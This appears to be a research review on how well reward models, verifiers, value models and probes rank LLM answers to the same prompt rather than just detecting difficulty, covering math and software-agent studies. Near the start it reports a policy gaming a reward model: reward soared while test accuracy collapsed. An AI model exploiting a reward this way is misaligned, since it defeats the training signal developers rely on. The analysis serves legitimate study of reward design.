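The best within-prompt result comes from a reward model that scores complete solutions. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), Tao, Kulikov and colleagues propose combining a reward model with a rule-based answer checker to train a language model on mathematics. To test whether the reward model was reliable enough, they took all the answers from one training step and kept the mixed groups. They then measured how well AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, separated the answers the checker had passed from those it had failed.

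The AUROC within a group had a mean of 0.79 and a median of 0.92. It was 0.9 or higher in 56.8 percent of groups and between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance, in 13.7 percent.

The mean is probably the fairer summary, because AUROC is coarse in small groups. If a group has eight answers, as in the paper's main training runs, and only one is correct, a random scorer will get a perfect AUROC one time in eight. But a random scorer would not come close to reaching 0.9 in more than half of the groups.

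The labels also contain some errors. On a separate set of problems with awkward answer formats, one version of the checker recognised only 68 percent of correct answers and another only 39 percent. The AUROC test used problems whose answers are easier to check, so the error rate should be lower, but the AUROC figures still measure agreement with the checker rather than correctness.

The reward model was also unsafe to train against, even though it ranked one batch of answers well. When Tao and colleagues used it as the only reward on problems with hard-to-check answers, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Between steps 50 and 100, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 percent to below 20 percent. Their training method compares each answer with others in its group, so a constant added to the reward of every answer to a problem could not have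 caused the collapse. The language model must have produced bad answers that the reward model ranked above better ones to the same problem.

The study doesn't report a pooled AUROC for the same answers, so it doesn't show how much the raw scores also vary with difficulty. The result also may not apply to verifiers trained on separate right-or-wrong labels. Tao and colleagues describe reward models in general as trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which rewards only ranking answers to the same prompt correctly. If AceMath-7B-RM's developers used that loss, they trained it for the same skill that this test measures.

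### Confidence with difficulty held roughly fixed

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents another positive result, for a method called XConf. After a model has attempted a task, it states how confident it is. XConf then finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right on them. It shows the model this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the success rate. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs labels for the earlier tasks.

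The researchers tested XConf with four models on nine benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to software repair. To control for difficulty, they compared a correct and an incorrect attempt only if the other three models had the same success rate on both questions. XConf's AUROC on these matched pairs was 0.79, and it beat chance in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The confidence that models stated without XConf had an AUROC of about 0.74, which is 0.05 lower.

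This is weaker evidence of judgment than a same-question test. With one attempt per model, the success rate of three models can take only four values, so matched questions can still differ widely in difficulty. The control also doesn't account for difficulty specific to the model being scored. If Claude is unusually weak at a certain kind of problem, the other models' results won't show it, but Claude's own record, which XConf uses, will. A scorer that gave every answer to a question the same score could therefore still beat 0.5 on the matched pairs.

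Another experiment in the paper suggests that such information matters. On the six benchmarks that don't involve agents, finding earlier tasks by similarity of meaning alone, without matching for difficulty, gave an average AUROC of 0.732. The full method reached 0.833, and random earlier tasks gave 0.494. Most of XConf's advantage over guessing was therefore available from the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues also found that removing the stated confidence from the search hurt performance more than removing any other element. The model states its confidence after producing its answer, so this confidence may carry some information about the attempt.

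### Reasoning verifiers on easy and hard problems

Generative verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models as prompted verifiers. These were GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The same models also produced the answers, each trying every one of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models. For each problem, each verifier then judged eight answers from each model, four correct and four incorrect where possible.

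The verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but their rejection of incorrect answers showed no clear trend. A verifier that simply marked down answers to hard problems would also reject more of the incorrect ones.

The researchers' explanation is that these verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct answer because it differs from its own. The researchers used another language model to look for such mistakes and found them in 39.1 percent of the false rejections on hard problems. That is a large share, but most of the false rejections remain unexplained.

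The flat rejection rate may also result from two opposing effects. Verifiers catch the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. Weak models produce a larger share of the wrong answers on easy problems, which should raise the rejection rate there. A tendency to reject more answers to hard problems could offset this.

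Pooling easy and hard problems makes such a verifier look better than it is, even if difficulty affects only how often it accepts correct answers. In the earlier example with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the verifier might reject 70 percent of wrong answers to both kinds of problem, but accept 95 percent of correct answers to the easy ones and 60 percent to the hard ones. For a two-way verdict with half credit for ties, AUROC is the average of the acceptance rate for correct answers and the rejection rate for incorrect ones. It is therefore 0.825 on easy problems and 0.65 on hard ones, or about 0.74 on average. In the pooled data, 90 percent of the correct answers are to easy problems, so the overall acceptance rate for correct answers is 91.5 percent and the pooled AUROC is about 0.81.

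Using more capable verifiers didn't fix the problem in this study. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard problems, the average of their rates of accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones levelled off at around 0.65. The exact figures are out of date, because stronger models have since appeared and will find fewer of these problems hard. Verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict still accepted more correct answers on easier problems, although their rejection of wrong answers followed a different pattern.

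### Why the results differ

These studies differ in their tasks, models and tests, so comparing their AUROCs directly doesn't show why the scores differ. Changes made within a single study are better evidence.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* provides the clearest test of how much position in the answer matters. The researchers kept the answers, labels and logit gap the same and changed only which tokens they averaged over. Averages over short openings already ranked questions by difficulty, and the ranking mostly stopped improving at around 1,000 tokens. But these averages were close to chance at comparing answers to the same question. Within-question AUROC rose as the window extended towards the end of the answer, and short endings did better than openings of the same length. Using only the final answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.633, slightly better than the 0.615 for the whole text.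 Weighting a vote among 256 answers by certainty over the last 500 tokens gave 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with 78.7 percent for an unweighted vote.

This is expected if most mistakes happen partway through the answer. The prompt is complete before the answer begins, so a scorer can estimate difficulty immediately. A score computed from the first 48 tokens can't reflect a wrong step at token 3,000 unless something earlier already made that mistake likely.

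Replacing a probe with a trained language model made no clear difference when only the first 48 tokens of an answer were available. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model often used for classification, on the same openings that the probe used. The fine-tuned DeBERTa had a within-question AUROC of 0.719, compared with 0.740 for the probe. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B also did worse than the probe.

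Probes can also rank finished answers. In another experiment, Kirin trained probes on the differences between the hidden states of two candidate answers to the same question. The best probe chose one of the top candidates in about 64 percent of groups, against 28 percent for a random choice. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the wrong candidates in mathematics and coding were deliberately corrupted correct answers, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. Probes trained on shuffled labels also scored 33 to 42 percent, for reasons Kirin could not identify. Still, the result suggests that probes' poor performance on early tokens isn't a general weakness.

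The effect of the training data is the hardest to separate from the other factors. Bulut's main probe was trained on pooled labels and used only the opening of each answer, while Kirin's ranking probe was trained on pairs within a question and used whole answers. AceMath-7B-RM also scores whole answers and may have been trained on pairs too. Bulut's second kind of probe was trained differently but still used only the opening, and it improved little, so the short opening was probably the main limit in that experiment. The missing comparison is a language model fine-tuned on right-or-wrong labels for individual answers, as in the original GSM8K verifier, and tested on finished answers with both pooled and within-prompt AUROC.

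## Value models and step-by-step reward models

Before an answer begins, a value model should predict the pass rate, so a scorer that measures only difficulty is what a developer wants at that point. That scorer is no longer enough when the developer uses its predictions to choose between continuations of the same answer.

### Why the pass rate makes a good baseline

When developers update a model in reinforcement learning, the average they subtract from each reward is the *baseline*. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, write the update as

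$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes that answer, and $b(x)$ is the baseline. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0.$$

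The baseline does change how much the update varies from sample to sample, and the prompt's average reward is close to the best choice for reducing that variation. With this baseline, on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and an incorrect one −0.9. With a pass rate of 0.1, the advantages are 0.9 and −0.1, so the less likely outcome always has the larger effect.

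This argument requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to. A perfect judge of finished answers would make a useless baseline, since it would predict every reward exactly, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. (A value model may use the answer so far when it provides the baseline for the next token.)

Choi and colleagues deliberately built a scorer that predicts difficulty. Their method, POISE, uses a linear probe on the model's activations from the prompt and one sampled answer, plus measures of the model's uncertainty. The probe is trained to predict the average reward of the other answers to the prompt, so it isn't trained to judge the answer in its input. During training, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and the probe uses each answer to compute the baseline for the other. In tests on four models, the probe predicted pass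 rates on new prompts about as well as a separate value model the size of the language model, and often better.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, show the effect of such a baseline on long failed answers. They give failures a reward of −1 and successes +1. Failures of more than 20,000 tokens had average advantages close to 0 on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model on one answer per prompt, and it averaged 80.9 percent on seven benchmarks. A method that uses the same baseline for every prompt in a batch peaked at 70.4 percent and then declined. The better baseline probably explains part of this difference, but Shen and colleagues' method also gives each token its own advantage and favours training prompts of medium difficulty.

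### The prompt mean and the residual

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, split the value of a partial answer $z$ to problem $x$ into two parts:

$$V(z) = \mu(x) + \nu(z), \qquad \mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[V(z) \mid x].$$

The first part, $\mu(x)$, is the average value over partial answers to the problem. The second, $\nu(z)$, is how much better or worse this partial answer is than that average. Alternative continuations from the same point, which the paper calls siblings, have the same $\mu(x)$, so $\nu$ alone determines which is best.

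Suppose two continuations of an easy problem have values of 0.9 and 0.7, and two continuations of a hard problem have values of 0.3 and 0.1. The means are 0.8 and 0.2. A scorer that gives each continuation its problem's mean is off by only 0.1 each time and accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the four values. But it can't help choose between continuations of the same problem, because it gives them the same score.

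Wang and colleagues' general proposition is that a scorer whose output depends only on $\mu(x)$ and rises with it has the highest across-problem AUROC of any function of the problem. Such a scorer ranks problems by their odds of success, $\mu/(1-\mu)$, because these odds also rise with $\mu$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepting the cases with the highest odds captures the most successes for any given number of failures accepted.

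The same scorer gives all siblings equal scores, so choosing the highest score amounts to choosing at random. If $z^{(0)}$ is the continuation that the model would have produced anyway and $\bar\nu$ is the average residual of the candidates, the expected gain from choosing is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\nu] - \mathbb{E}[\nu(z^{(0)})],$$

because $\mu(x)$ cancels. The gain is negative if the alternatives are worse on average than the default.

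The proposition also gives a sufficient level of accuracy. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the chosen candidate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because its score may be too high by $\varepsilon$ while the best candidate's score is too low by $\varepsilon$. In the example above, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the siblings differ by 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't rule out choosing the worse sibling. The errors have to be small compared with the differences between siblings, and a low average error over many problems doesn't ensure that.

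### Searching with scorers that mostly know the problem

Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used a version that another team had trained to reason in six steps, using continuous vectors instead of words. They trained several small models, which they call readers, to predict from these vectors whether the final answer would be correct. The readers did not receive the text of the problem.

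The researchers created siblings by adding random noise to the vectors. Each group had 16 noisy continuations and one without noise. The researchers estimated each continuation's true value by running it to the end 16 times. The last column below covers pairs of siblings whose estimated values differed by at least 0.25.

| Reader | AUROC across problems | Rank correlation among siblings | Better sibling chosen |
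|---|---|---|---|
| LTO, an earlier reward model | 0.852 | 0.084 | 61.1% |
| Two-layer probe | 0.855 | 0.103 | 62.2% |
| CLR, the paper's own reader | 0.827 | 0.099 | 59.6% |
| CLR with a pretrained text encoder | 0.821 | 0.101 | 60.0% |

The readers predicted which problems the model would solve, but they ranked solutions to the same problem barely better than chance. They had learned to detect difficulty from the vectors alone, so withholding the problem did not prevent them from grading difficulty.

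The researchers then used the readers to guide a search. They tested 90 combinations of reader and search settings on 300 problems, and none beat the model's ordinary answers, which were correct 42.3 percent of the time. The best combination scored 0.9 percentage points lower (interval −4.7 to 2.9). Better options did exist, since at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct on 53.3 percent of the problems. A wide search guided by values computed with the answer key reached 70.6 percent.

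Some features of the test made ranking difficult. In 54.1 percent of the groups, all the siblings had the same estimated value. The researchers left those groups out of the correlation, but a search would also gain nothing by ranking the siblings in them. Estimates based on 16 runs are also noisy, which lowers the correlation, although noise is a weaker explanation for the poor results on pairs with a large gap. Neither smaller perturbations nor an added ranking loss fixed the poor ranking. The model was small and used an unusual form of reasoning, and the added noise made its answers worse on average, so the exact figures may not apply to large models that reason in words.

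### A value network that could not pick the next step

Similar evidence had already come from models that reason in words. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, trains a value network alongside the language model. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) examined this network in a 7-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations, and checked whether the network scored the best step highest. For most of training, it did so little more often than the 20 percent expected by chance.

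The network's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that a network's predictions account for, and by this usual measure the network looked well trained. However, a network can reach a high explained variance by predicting $\mu$, as the scorer in the four-value example did. Explained variance also rises when the network correctly predicts the outcome late in an answer, after it is already settled, but neither kind of prediction helps much in choosing the next step.

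The five steps differed enough for the best one to be detected, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Their alternative to the value network identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training. It restarts the language model from each step, samples nine continuations by default, and uses their average reward as the value.

The network's errors also grew over the course of an answer. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Replacing the network with sampled continuations let the 7-billion-parameter model match PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, even though each training iteration took up to twice as long.

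### What newer critics improve

Several papers from 2026 report better value models, or critics. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an ordinary critic is limited because it must produce a number in a single pass through the network, which may be too little computation for a hard prediction. In their tests, critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between training runs.

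The critic GenAC writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It is instructed to assess how difficult the problem is, then infer the answering model's ability, and then look for progress, errors or confusion in the partial solution. The instructions also include the answering model's average success rate. In principle, then, the critic considers both $\mu$ and $\nu$.

Shan and colleagues directly tested how well critics rank candidates for the same prompt. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest score to the candidate with the highest true value.

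| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic was clearly better, but it still failed to pick the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time. A language model trained with it averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 percent for one trained with an ordinary critic and 50.2 percent for one trained with GRPO, which has no critic. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as one with standard PPO.

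Prompting a capable model is a poor substitute for this training. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's lack of information about the answering model. A prompted judge can decide whether a step is correct without that information, but it can't accurately predict how often a particular model will succeed from there.

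*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) addresses training stability. Many critics can predict values outside the possible range of rewards, such as 1.5 when the maximum is 1. Qi and colleagues restrict predictions to the valid range and train the critic on the final reward. A common alternative is to train the critic partly on its own earlier predictions. In their experiments, this pushed explained variance close to 1 because the critic was evaluated partly against its own predictions, but training remained unstable.

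With one answer per prompt, their method matched or beat a group-based method that used 16. It also had a higher explained variance than an older critic, this time measured against actual rewards. These results show that the critic is better, but not that it ranks siblings better, because explained variance still combines $\mu$ and $\nu$. The same applies to a variant whose critic also receives the reference answer, which could help it detect that a solution is going wrong or only help it estimate how hard the problem is.

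Shen and colleagues focus on what the critic learns before reinforcement learning begins. Among the initial model's answers of more than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0 percent were correct. A critic trained only on those answers could learn that long answers fail. For a later version of the model, 61.8 percent of such answers were correct. The researchers therefore pretrained the critic on answers from models of different strengths, which improved its early predictions. (The mixed dataset was also a different size, so variety may not be the only cause.)

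Their training results provide indirect evidence that this critic learns something about $\nu$. In group-based training, the group average already accounts for difficulty, so a critic that predicted only $\mu$ would have little to add. Yet a 397-billion-parameter model trained with the critic averaged 87.3 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 percent for a strong version of GRPO, with prompts sampled uniformly in both runs. A direct test of sibling ranking, like Shan and colleagues', would be more convincing, especially since they didn't systematically measure variation between training runs.

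### Step labels that include the problem's difficulty

Process reward models have the same problem when their labels come from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd. The expected share of successful continuations from a step is the value after that step, $\mu(x) + \nu(z)$, so every step label for a problem contains the same prompt mean, $\mu(x)$.

Hard labels, which are positive if any of the eight continuations succeeds, don't remove it. If each continuation succeeds with probability $v$, the chance of a positive label is

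$$1 - (1-v)^8.$$

If a sound but routine first step leaves the chance of success unchanged, its label depends on the problem's pass rate. The step almost always gets a positive label when the pass rate is 0.9, but it gets a negative label 43 percent of the time when the pass rate is 0.1 and 92 percent of the time when it is 0.01. On easy problems, faulty steps can get positive labels. If the model recovers from an error 30 percent of the time, the faulty step gets a positive label 94 percent of the time.

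In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team argue that continuation labels effectively turn a process reward model into a value model. They tested their models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. One model trained on continuation labels passed 90.2 percent of the flawless solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), but only 28.0 percent of those to olympiad problems.

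A second experiment compared sources of labels. The first two rows of the table use the same 860,000 solutions with different labels. The overall score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Source of step labels | Flawless GSM8K solutions passed | Flawless olympiad solutions passed | First olympiad error found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
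| Continuations | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% | 46.5 |
| People (264,000 solutions) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% | 56.5 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% | 28.9 |

The fall from 91.2 to 41.3 percent is consistent with a model that marks down sound steps because the problem is hard. Olympiad solutions are also harder to check, but that can't explain why the models trained on the other labels passed so many more of them. The model in the last row, trained on Math-Shepherd's data, was also trained on continuation labels, but it passed nearly everything, including most of the flawed solutions. Continuation labels can therefore fail in more than one way, depending on the problems and on the models that write the solutions and continuations.

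Requiring more successful continuations for a positive label made the results worse. This is consistent with the arithmetic. If at least four of eight continuations had to succeed, a sound step on a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 would get a positive label only 0.5 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which a prompted judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40 percent of the data.

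Best-of-8 selection gave almost the reverse ranking. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model trained on the team's own continuation labels reached 65.9 percent, compared with 65.3 for the judge's labels and 64.9 for human labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N rewards right answers even when the reasoning is wrong. Another likely reason is that all eight candidates answer the same problem, so errors in judging its difficulty matter less.

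But those errors don't always cancel. These tests scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. If every step of two equally good solutions has a value of 0.5, a three-step solution scores 0.125 and a six-step one only 0.016. The prompt mean then penalises longer solutions, especially on hard problems. For models trained on continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score because it already reflects the whole solution. This worked better in their tests.

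### Rewarding progress between steps

Another way to remove the shared part is to reward the change in value. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score each step by how much it raises or lowers the chance of a correct final answer. If $V_h$ is the value after step $h$ and $\nu_h$ is its residual, then

$$V_h - V_{h-1} = \big(\mu(x) + \nu_h\big) - \big(\mu(x) + \nu_{h-1}\big) = \nu_h - \nu_{h-1}.$$

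The prompt mean cancels out, as does any advantage gained from earlier steps. In the paper's example, a search compares steps from two different partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the first step because it started from a more promising position, while ranking by progress would favour the second.

The sum of the progress over a whole answer depends on difficulty again, because the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the pass rate, which is the ordinary advantage. Setlur and colleagues point out that progress measured with the model in training therefore adds nothing to standard reinforcement learning. They measure it with a second model, called a prover. If the prover is so strong that it succeeds after almost any step, or so weak that it always fails, every change is close to zero.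 A useful prover succeeds after some steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than the model in training.

Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict this progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Search with these verifiers was more than 8 percent more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6 percent over outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth to a fifth as many samples. The researchers always added progress to the usual value or outcome reward, so these gains show that it is a useful addition but don't show whether it is enough on its own.

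Progress is also harder to estimate than value. With eight continuations and a true value near 0.5, each value estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Most steps change the chance of success by much less than that. Training on many examples can average out some of this noise, but only if the verifier learns $\nu$. A verifier that has learned only $\mu$ would predict zero progress at every step.

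## Verifiers for code and software agents

Tests are the usual way to check a program, but running them requires a working copy of the project, and many projects have few tests or none. Developers therefore also train verifiers that score code without running it. The training labels still come from unit tests, with 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. Training on these labels one answer at a time rewards a verifier for learning how difficult each task is, as it does in mathematics.

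### Learning from test results

A software agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. It starts from an *issue*, such as a bug report, and produces a *patch*, a set of proposed edits. Its *trajectory* is the record of everything it wrote, did and saw. The issue serves as the prompt, and each trajectory with its patch is one rollout. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 issues from Python projects.

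Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, let agents attempt issues from several collections and ran each issue's tests on the patches. From more than 400,000 trajectories they kept about 100,000. They then fine-tuned a language model to read a trajectory with its patch and answer "yes" or "no" in a single token. The score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Like the GSM8K verifier's loss, this loss uses one attempt and one label at a time. The researchers dropped issues that no attempt had solved, because the tests for such issues are often unfair. This removed the groups in which every attempt failed but kept those in which every attempt succeeded.

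Issues differ greatly in difficulty. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports that differences between tasks accounted for at least 71 percent of the variance in outcomes in each of four collections of repeated agent runs. In the earlier example with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the prompt explained only 64 percent of the variance, yet a scorer that measured only difficulty could classify 90 percent of the answers correctly.

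A verifier's accuracy is hard to interpret because it could come from recognising easy issues rather than correct solutions. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier on about 119,000 trajectories, which are records of agents' attempts to resolve software issues. The verifier writes an analysis before its verdict. On issues held out of training, its accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 57 percent for the original model. But 66 percent of the test attempts were successful, so a verifier that approved everything would have scored 66 percent. On issues from one of the three sources, the trained verifier scored 62 percent, below the 68 percent it would have scored by approving everything. Overall, it accepted 85 percent of successful attempts and rejected 64 percent of failed ones, so it had learned to distinguish them to some extent, but it could have done this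 by recognising easy issues.

### Predicting whether a program is correct

Campos and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC for short programs. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote ten programs for each problem and then judged their own programs with a one-word verdict. The researchers compared six predictors:

- *confidence*, the probability the model gives to the verdict "yes"
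- a linear *probe* on the hidden state just before the verdict
- *LAT*, which finds a direction in the hidden states that separates passing from failing programs for the same problem
- a *value probe*, which reads only a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict
- *counterfactual simulation*, which copies that part into the model's runs on other programs and checks how far their verdicts move towards "yes"
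- *EigenScore*, the score for whole problems mentioned earlier

One set of tests tried the predictors on a new programming language. The researchers used the same contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept each problem on the same side of the train-test split in all three languages. The table shows the probe's AUROC at three positions: just before the verdict, at the end of the program, and at the end of the problem, before the model had written any code.

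| Model and position | Same language, pooled | Same language, within problem | New language, pooled | New language, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before the verdict | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| Qwen, end of program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen, end of problem | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| GPT-OSS, before the verdict | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
| GPT-OSS, end of program | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
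| GPT-OSS, end of problem | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |

For Qwen, a probe given only the problem did as well on pooled AUROC as one given both the problem and the program. The problem-only probe's within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, because its input is the same for every program written for a given problem. The small departures from 0.5 presumably come from numerical noise, and they suggest that differences of 0.02 or 0.03 elsewhere in the table mean little.

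GPT-OSS is an exception. The researchers trained its probe on pooled pass-or-fail labels, but it still ranked programs for the same problem well in a familiar language, so such training doesn't always produce a difficulty detector. The probe lost most of this ability in a new language, so the cue it used must have been specific to the familiar one.

The other predictors that score individual programs were no better in a new language. Their within-problem AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64 for both models, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when problems were pooled. This includes LAT, even though it learns only from differences between programs for the same problem. For Qwen, the model's own confidence, which needs no training, had the best within-problem AUROC, at 0.629.

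The researchers also tested whether predictors transfer between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic contest problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen, predictors fitted on LiveCodeBench had pooled AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, only slightly below the 0.59 to 0.69 of predictors fitted on BigCodeBench itself. Predictors fitted on BigCodeBench reached 0.70 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench. Campos and colleagues conclude that the predictors transfer largely because they recognise problems on which the model tends to fail. This is plausible for the change of benchmark, but it is an inference, because the within-problem figures cover only the change of language.

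Predictions of a second target, whether the model's verdict was right, transferred much less well. Qwen's trained predictors fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below chance, when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. A problem's difficulty helps predict whether a program will fail, but not whether the model's verdict on that program will be right.

Campos and colleagues recommend using such predictors to decide which problems need real tests, but advise against using them to choose among programs for the same problem. They had both models judge without reasoning first, which put GPT-OSS at a disadvantage. Letting it reason raised the pooled AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of 498 programs.

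### Two verifiers with equal selection and unequal training

Shum and colleagues found a case where best-of-N was a misleading test of a verifier, even though best-of-N gives no credit for recognising difficulty.

Selections by two early verifiers, A and B, raised an agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The verifiers' AUCs differed by 0.095, and A's calibration error was about a third of B's. When each verifier was then used as the reward for training an agent, the agent improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

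Best-of-N depends only on which attempt the verifier ranks first. Suppose an issue has two correct and two incorrect attempts. One verifier ranks them correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, and another ranks them correct, incorrect, incorrect, correct. Both select a correct attempt, but their within-issue AUROCs are 1 and 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the second verifier would reward both incorrect attempts more than one of the correct ones.

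Shum and colleagues conclude that developers should check AUC and calibration as well as best-of-N. But they compute AUC over a pool of 32 attempts at each of 500 issues, so at most one in 500 of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts comes from a single issue. Almost all of the 0.095 gap in AUC must therefore come from comparisons between issues. Their training method makes no such comparisons, because it normalizes over the 16 attempts at each issue. If A had only been better at telling easy issues from hard ones, this normalization would have removed its advantage.

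Their theoretical argument, that a share of 1 − AUC of all correct-incorrect pairs pushes training in the wrong direction, has the same gap. It holds for pairs from the same issue. A constant added to every score for a prompt can reverse the order of attempts at different issues, but it leaves the average update unchanged, even without group normalization, because it acts like a baseline.

Poor calibration can also be harmless in this kind of training. If one verifier scores four attempts 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another scores them 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the two verifiers may be calibrated very differently, but group normalization produces the same advantages from both sets of scores.

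The most likely explanation is that A was also better at ranking the attempts below the top one on the same issue. A within-issue AUROC would test this, but Shum and colleagues don't report it. The verifiers' training data also differed. Both had 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several agent models and sources, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from Claude alone and one source of issues, with four failures for every success. The agent in training was a Qwen model, and B may have been worse at grading its attempts because they differed from B's training data.

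Conversely, verifiers with similar AUCs can differ greatly in how well they select among attempts. The table compares three trained verifiers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an agent model that solved 51.6 percent of the issues in a single attempt.

| Verifier | Longest input (tokens) | Pooled AUC | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 32,000 | 0.776 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 76,000 | 0.758 | 53.2% |
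| SWE-RM | 256,000 | 0.783 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym verifier's AUC was within 0.01 of SWE-RM's, but using it to choose among 32 attempts was no better than making one attempt. Input length explains part of this, because a verifier can't select an attempt that is too long for it to score. In a separate test, only 12.5 percent of trajectories fitted into 32,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, 88 percent fitted, so length is a weaker explanation for the DeepSWE verifier's result.

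Neither measure shows how a verifier ranks the attempts at an issue when all of them fail. A learned verifier still gives those attempts different scores, and those differences affect training. Shum and colleagues got their best training results by adding the verifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward of 1 for passing the tests. A failed attempt then can't outscore a successful one, and the verifier mostly ranks attempts with the same test result. An agent trained this way solved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent for one trained with tests alone.

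### What the agent's commentary reveals

A trajectory contains much more than the patch, and a verifier may rely on any of it. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful, with parts of each trajectory removed. They then had each verifier choose among 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified.

| Verifier's input | Accuracy | Best-of-26 |
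|---|---|---|
| Patch and trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
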